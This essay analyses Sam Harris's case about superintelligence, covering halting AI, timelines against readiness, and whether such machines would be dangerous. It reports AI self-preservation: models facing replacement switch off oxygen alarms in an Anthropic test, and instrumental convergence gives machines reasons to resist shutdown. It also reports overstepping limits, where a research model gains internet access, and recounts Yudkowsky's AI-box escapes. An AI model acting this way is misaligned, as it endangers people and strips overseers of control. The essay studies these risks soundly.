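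A leading AI developer can stop in the middle of a race, and OpenAI has already done so. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026, that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It then resumed training without live internet access, and it now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But the 11-day pause was meant to make the work safer, and OpenAI always intended to continue.

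In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a more lasting measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in the magazine Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it, and an American law alone would not bind China.

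The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. His office published his appeal, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, on November 30, 2026. He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. A country could meet all of these conditions for developing AI and still work toward superintelligence.

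James O'Sullivan objects to calling AGI inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 9, 2025), he describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives present AGI as a natural force, when it depends on particular decisions about money and infrastructure. He writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us." In his account, investors then fund AGI because it seems near, researchers join the companies where the future appears to be taking shape, and governments put off regulation to avoid holding back their own firms.

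O'Sullivan is right that progress in AI consists of choices. But a prediction that attracts money and talent is more likely to come true, so his account of how the belief spreads gives Harris another reason to expect progress to continue. O'Sullivan's suspicion of executives who profit from the prediction also doesn't apply to Harris, who doesn't run an AI company.

In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti (2026) gives a more concrete reason to think that a halt could work. Advancing the most capable AI takes hundreds of billions of dollars and a small pool of experts who move among a few companies, and only the United States and China are in contention, so governments would have few organizations to control. Borretti adds that societies do give up valuable technologies out of caution, and he cites nuclear power as "effectively illegal everywhere." That is an exaggeration. China is building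 many reactors, which shows that a technology some countries reject can advance in another. The number of organizations could also grow as better chips and methods make a given level of ability cheaper to reach.

Borretti also objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen. People can't control the world a million years from now, but they do have some control over what they build today. Harris's conclusion is weaker because it has no deadline. A 50-year halt would matter a great deal to the people living through it, but only a permanent halt would prove him wrong.

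### Harris on stopping

Harris has never campaigned to stop AI. At TED he proposed a Manhattan Project to avoid an arms race and make AI safe, "not to build it, because I think we'll inevitably do that." At the end of 2025 he still ruled out a halt under any regime.

In the April 2026 conversation, Tristan Harris challenged this way of thinking. He said that belief in inevitability gives the builders an excuse, since nobody feels guilty about doing what somebody else would have done anyway. He compared AI to an asteroid that people are making, which would disappear if everybody stopped working on it. He did not predict that they would stop, but he argued that people who assume there is no other path will never find one. He also proposed a ban on AI that repeatedly rewrites itself without human involvement, with prison sentences for violators. As evidence that enemies can cooperate on survival,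 he cited the water treaty between India and Pakistan and the 2024 understanding between the United States and China to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons.

Sam Harris accepted much of this. When Tristan Harris listed the reasons the US and Chinese governments distrust each other, Sam Harris replied that there has to be "a carve out for the end of the world." He called it insane to treat all top-down control as a threat to freedom. He also said that, at least in America, the people whose minds would have to change to solve the coordination problem could be counted on one or two hands.

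That last remark is hard to reconcile with "there's no brake to pull." If a dozen people could solve the problem by changing their minds, there is a brake, and they are choosing not to use it. His premise that progress will continue is then a prediction about what people will choose, and new laws or a frightening accident could prove it wrong.

Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl "might be the best-case scenario at this point," because it could get China and America to negotiate. In 2016 he had said that only something that destroyed civilization could stop progress, and Chernobyl did not destroy civilization. But he imagined the two countries working out how to "move the final yards into the end zone safely" rather than agreeing to stop.

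## Third step: why Harris says the time left does not matter

In 2016, AI researchers most often reassured Harris by saying that superintelligence was a long way off, probably 50 or 100 years. He told the TED audience that he found such remarks frightening. One researcher, whom he did not name, had compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

The comparison comes from Andrew Ng, who made it in 2015 as chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Ng meant that the problem was distant and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet, just as nobody can reduce overcrowding on Mars before people have landed there.

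Harris calls the reassurance that superintelligence is far off a non sequitur, a conclusion that doesn't follow, because nobody knows how long it will take to get ready. In the 2018 conversation that MIRI transcribed, he said that 10 years is too little if making it safe takes 12. He described being ready there as knowing how to build the machines safely and having an economy and a society that can absorb them.

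He illustrates this with Russell's story of an alien message saying that the aliens will arrive in 50 years. Nobody would ignore it just because 50 years is a long time. The story works well against complacency, but the aliens already exist and have a fixed arrival date. AI has no fixed date, and people are building it themselves, so they can learn about it and change it along the way.

### Arrival against readiness

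Harris compares the years until superintelligence arrives with the years people need to prepare for it (the readiness time). The danger is that superintelligence will arrive before people are ready.

Suppose getting ready is equally likely to take any time from 0 to 100 years of work. If superintelligence arrives after T years and people work on safety throughout, the chance that they will be unready is 1 − T/100. The last column of the table shows the chance if they don't start until half the time has gone.

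| Arrival | Chance of being unready if work starts now | Chance of being unready if work starts halfway |
|---|---|---|
| In 50 years | 50% | 75% |
| In 10 years | 90% | 95% |
| In 2 years | 98% | 99% |

Harris is right that people should be concerned about superintelligence. Even if it is 50 years away, they have only an even chance of being ready for it, so the distant date is no reason to dismiss the problem.

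The date does affect how concerned to be. The chance of being unready is 90 percent if superintelligence is 10 years away, 50 percent if it is 50 years away, and zero if it is 100 years away. A date more than 20 years away would also reassure anyone who had good reason to think that safety would take 20 years at most. Harris allowed for this in 2018 when he said that the time frame matters only to someone with a belief about how much time the work needs, which is a more careful claim than saying that the date doesn't matter at all.

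In this example, each year of work lowers the chance of being unready by one percentage point, whether superintelligence is 10 years away or 50, so wasting a year now forgoes the same reduction in either case. But people with 50 years left could make up for it later by hiring more researchers, which probably wouldn't be possible with only two years left.

The range of 0 to 100 years is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the readiness time. The example also assumes that the two lengths of time are independent, which Yudkowsky doubts. He told Harris in 2018 that he feared an aligned machine would take two years longer to build than one built carelessly. If so, the carelessly built machine comes first whether it arrives in 2030 or 2080. A distant date would then be no comfort, as Harris says, but an early start wouldn't help much either unless it shortened those last two years.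 The careful builders would need a lead over everyone else, or an agreement that made everyone wait.

### Was Hinton wrong to change his mind?

In their April 2026 conversation on Making Sense, Sam Harris asked Tristan Harris how Geoffrey Hinton could have missed the problem for so long. As far as Sam Harris knew, Hinton had given little credence to worries about alignment for years, and now he was almost as worried as Yudkowsky. Sam Harris didn't think Hinton had really learned anything new. He believed Hinton had changed his mind because progress came much faster than expected, and said this reasoning had "always been a non sequitur from my point of view."

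One can defend Hinton with Harris's own comparison. In May 2023 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. That month he gave a new estimate of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. If he thought safety would take about 20 years, he had reason to be calm before and alarmed afterward. Even someone with no idea how long safety would take should have become more worried. In the example above, the change raises the chance of being unready from 50–70 percent to 80–95 percent.

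Another of Hinton's reasons, unrelated to dates, was that he had come to suspect that digital machines learn better than brains, because many copies of one system can pool what each has learned. Harris cites the same ability when he argues that general machines will be superhuman from the start.

Tristan Harris told Sam Harris that he had changed his mind in much the same way. Around 2015 he went to a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He was frustrated that people there worried about a hypothetical AI while social media was already doing harm. He took the risk seriously only after researchers called him in January 2023 to warn of a huge jump in AI's abilities, and after he learned that GPT-4 would pass the bar exam. Since he had only one career, it was sensible to consider how soon each danger would arrive when choosing which to work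 on first.

Harris's argument is stronger against Hinton's earlier calm than against his later alarm. When Hinton thought superintelligence was 30 to 50 years away, he should already have been worried, unless he had reason to think it could be made safe fairly quickly.

### Preparing for the wrong machine

Ng's other point, that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology that doesn't exist yet, is harder to answer. Early safety work may address machines that nobody ends up building. For example, laboratories were expected to keep their strongest systems off the internet, but Harris admitted on The Diary Of A CEO that they had not.

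Harris returned to this in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares came on Making Sense. Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time on the problem of a superintelligence sealed off from the world, whose makers could only talk to it. Years earlier, he had played the machine in text chats, promising one person $10 and later another $20 if they could resist letting him out. Both let him out. Harris remarked that the real companies seemed to skip the stage of sealing the machine off.

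Yudkowsky replied that he had argued about sealed machines because his critics kept proposing them, such as a fortress on the moon to hold a superintelligence. He could not prove that future companies would be careless, so he argued that even careful ones would fail, because the machine could manipulate the people who talked to it. If he is right, careless companies are in even more danger, and the argument holds even though the expectation failed.

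Harris may have been too hard on himself, since he had raised the possibility in 2018, when he asked Yudkowsky whether the temptation to make money would stop laboratories from isolating their best systems at all. Yudkowsky said the sensible people he knew in the field wouldn't deliberately release such a system, though it worried him that some thought working offline would put them out of the race.

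Yudkowsky was surprised too. In 2025 he said he had expected machines to master mathematics and science before they could hold a conversation or write a school essay, and that the reverse had happened. Soares added that MIRI had first tried to solve alignment itself, but turned to warning the public after concluding that the work was falling too far behind progress in AI. MIRI's experience supports Ng, because an early start by people who took the problem seriously did not make anyone ready, but it also supports Harris, because it suggests that getting ready takes a long time.

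Some early ideas became useful later. Isolation looked obsolete in 2023, but OpenAI adopted a form of it after its pause in the autumn of 2026.

In the 2018 conversation, Yudkowsky said to ask people who would rather wait when they will start, what event will tell them to start, what they will do then and how long it will take. If they have no answers, he said, they are "just using it as an excuse." He doubted that any event would serve as a signal. By his account, two years before the Wright brothers flew, one of them thought flight was 50 years off, and Enrico Fermi said the same of a nuclear chain reaction two years before he oversaw one. These examples show that experts can badly overestimate the time left, but experts can also underestimate it, as physicists have done with fusion power since the 1950s.

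In 2015, a person who agreed with Ng could reasonably have told Yudkowsky that researchers should wait to start until there were general systems to study. By that standard, the time to start has come. Researchers can now test AI agents for deception and disobeying instructions, so they no longer have to guess what kind of machine they are preparing for.

### What depends on the dates now

Forecasts have shortened so much that people often disagree about dates by only months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027," Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. This is AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that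 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to the definition of superintelligence.

Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a multiple of 1.3 to 3 also plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. Before this, even Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of reaching it before 2029.

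The group's dates move a lot. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median date for a lesser milestone, fully automated programming, forward by more than a year in three months, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, treats "AI 2027" with open disbelief, noting that the year its authors had considered most likely was by then only six weeks away.

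Harris's argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. In the example, the chance of being unready is 98 percent if superintelligence arrives in two years, and still 88 percent if the forecasters are wrong by a decade and it arrives in 12.

But the time left greatly affects what people can do. With 30 years, governments could train a generation of safety researchers, try out laws and negotiate treaties. With one or two years, they could finish hardly any of this, and a deliberate slowdown would be the main way to gain time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and so wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

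People might need less time if they could leave some of the preparation to the machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this objection to its own case for preparing broadly. An aligned superintelligence could help solve the other problems, so on this view people only need to get alignment right beforehand. But Harris fears that rival states might go to war over who will build superintelligence, and it couldn't prevent a war that started before it existed.

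Waiting also has risks, which Harris's comparison leaves out. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay gives people more time to work on alignment but also more time to destroy themselves in other ways, such as with engineered organisms that a superintelligence might have helped them defend against. He concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is large compared with the other dangers, and to raise it otherwise.

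Nick Bostrom considers the interests of people alive today in his 2026 paper "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence." He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since without superintelligence everyone now living will die of old age or something else. A patient might accept considerable risk from such an operation, but might also delay it while the surgeons were improving quickly. McAleese and Bostrom both think the best date to build superintelligence depends on how dangerous it would be and how fast safety improves.

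### From superintelligence to danger

Harris's argument also needs the premise that superintelligence would be dangerous, because nobody would need to prepare for it if it were harmless. He supports this premise partly with comparisons to animals, including the ants on the building site and dogs. On The Diary Of A CEO, he asked listeners to imagine that dogs had invented people to improve dogs' lives. The invention would have worked well for about 10,000 years. But if a virus that killed 90 percent of its victims began jumping from dogs to people, people might kill every dog to save their children, and the dogs would never know why.

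The comparison shows that good treatment in the past doesn't guarantee good treatment later, and that the weaker party may not see the change coming. It doesn't show how likely such a change is with AI. Engineers can design a machine and test it before releasing it, which dogs never did with people.

Harris is probably right that most possible superhuman minds would be out of line with human well-being, but that doesn't determine which minds people will build. Most possible arrangements of aluminum can't fly, but airliners fly because engineers choose the rare arrangements that work. The share of possible minds that are out of line with human well-being matters only if engineers can't reliably choose the others.

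Yudkowsky thinks they can't because of how they make these systems. They adjust billions of numbers until a model gives the answers they want, without knowing what the numbers mean. In 2025 he compared testing such a model to the examinations of imperial China, which promoted candidates who wrote well about Confucian ethics. The examiners selected people who knew what examiners wanted to hear, and some of those people were corrupt.

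Pinker rejects the idea that intelligent machines would try to take over. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls it a fallacy that "intelligence implies a will to power." He argues that the two happen to go together in humans but need not in a machine. He also says that a system that turned people into paperclips in pursuit of a single goal would be "artificially stupid," and that no advanced society would build one and give it power.

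Yudkowsky agrees with Pinker that intelligence doesn't determine what a mind wants, but he disagrees that pursuing a pointless goal is a sign of stupidity. He asked Harris to imagine that a visitor from another dimension offered humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would make paperclips very cleverly, and they would keep growing food and doing research because both would help them make more. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be just as clever. Yudkowsky expects engineers to aim for something sensible, not paperclips, and get something else, because they don't know how to give a system a particular goal and make it last.

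A machine can resist its makers without desiring power. Soares gave Harris the example of a robot crossing a busy road to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it will avoid an oncoming bus, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running, and therefore a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Money, computing power and human trust are also useful for almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

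This reasoning answers Pinker's claim that a drive for power would have to be built in, but it doesn't prove that every superintelligence would resist. A robot that wanted to fetch coffee only while its owner still wanted it fetched would have no reason to stop its owner from switching it off. Yudkowsky accepts that people could build such a machine. He said in 2018 that he considered alignment difficult and slow but not impossible, so his case for danger depends on whether people learn how to do it in time.

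A resisting machine would also need enough power to succeed. *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's website, recounts an objection to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many domains, which is roughly Harris's definition. Someone asked Patel whether, by that definition, Donald Trump would be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Presidents get their way largely because of the offices they hold, and a brilliant machine without money, allies or access might achieve little. Harris would answer that companies are already giving AI access to almost everything.

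There is some evidence of machines resisting replacement. In the 2025 episode, Harris read out a magazine's account of an Anthropic simulation in which an executive was trapped in a room with dangerously little oxygen. Models that faced replacement by a system with different goals frequently switched off the alarms. Anthropic designed the test to bring out bad behavior, so it doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The models had not evolved a will to power. They may have switched off the alarms because they worked out that they couldn't pursue their goals if replaced, or because they were imitating the people whose writing they learned from.
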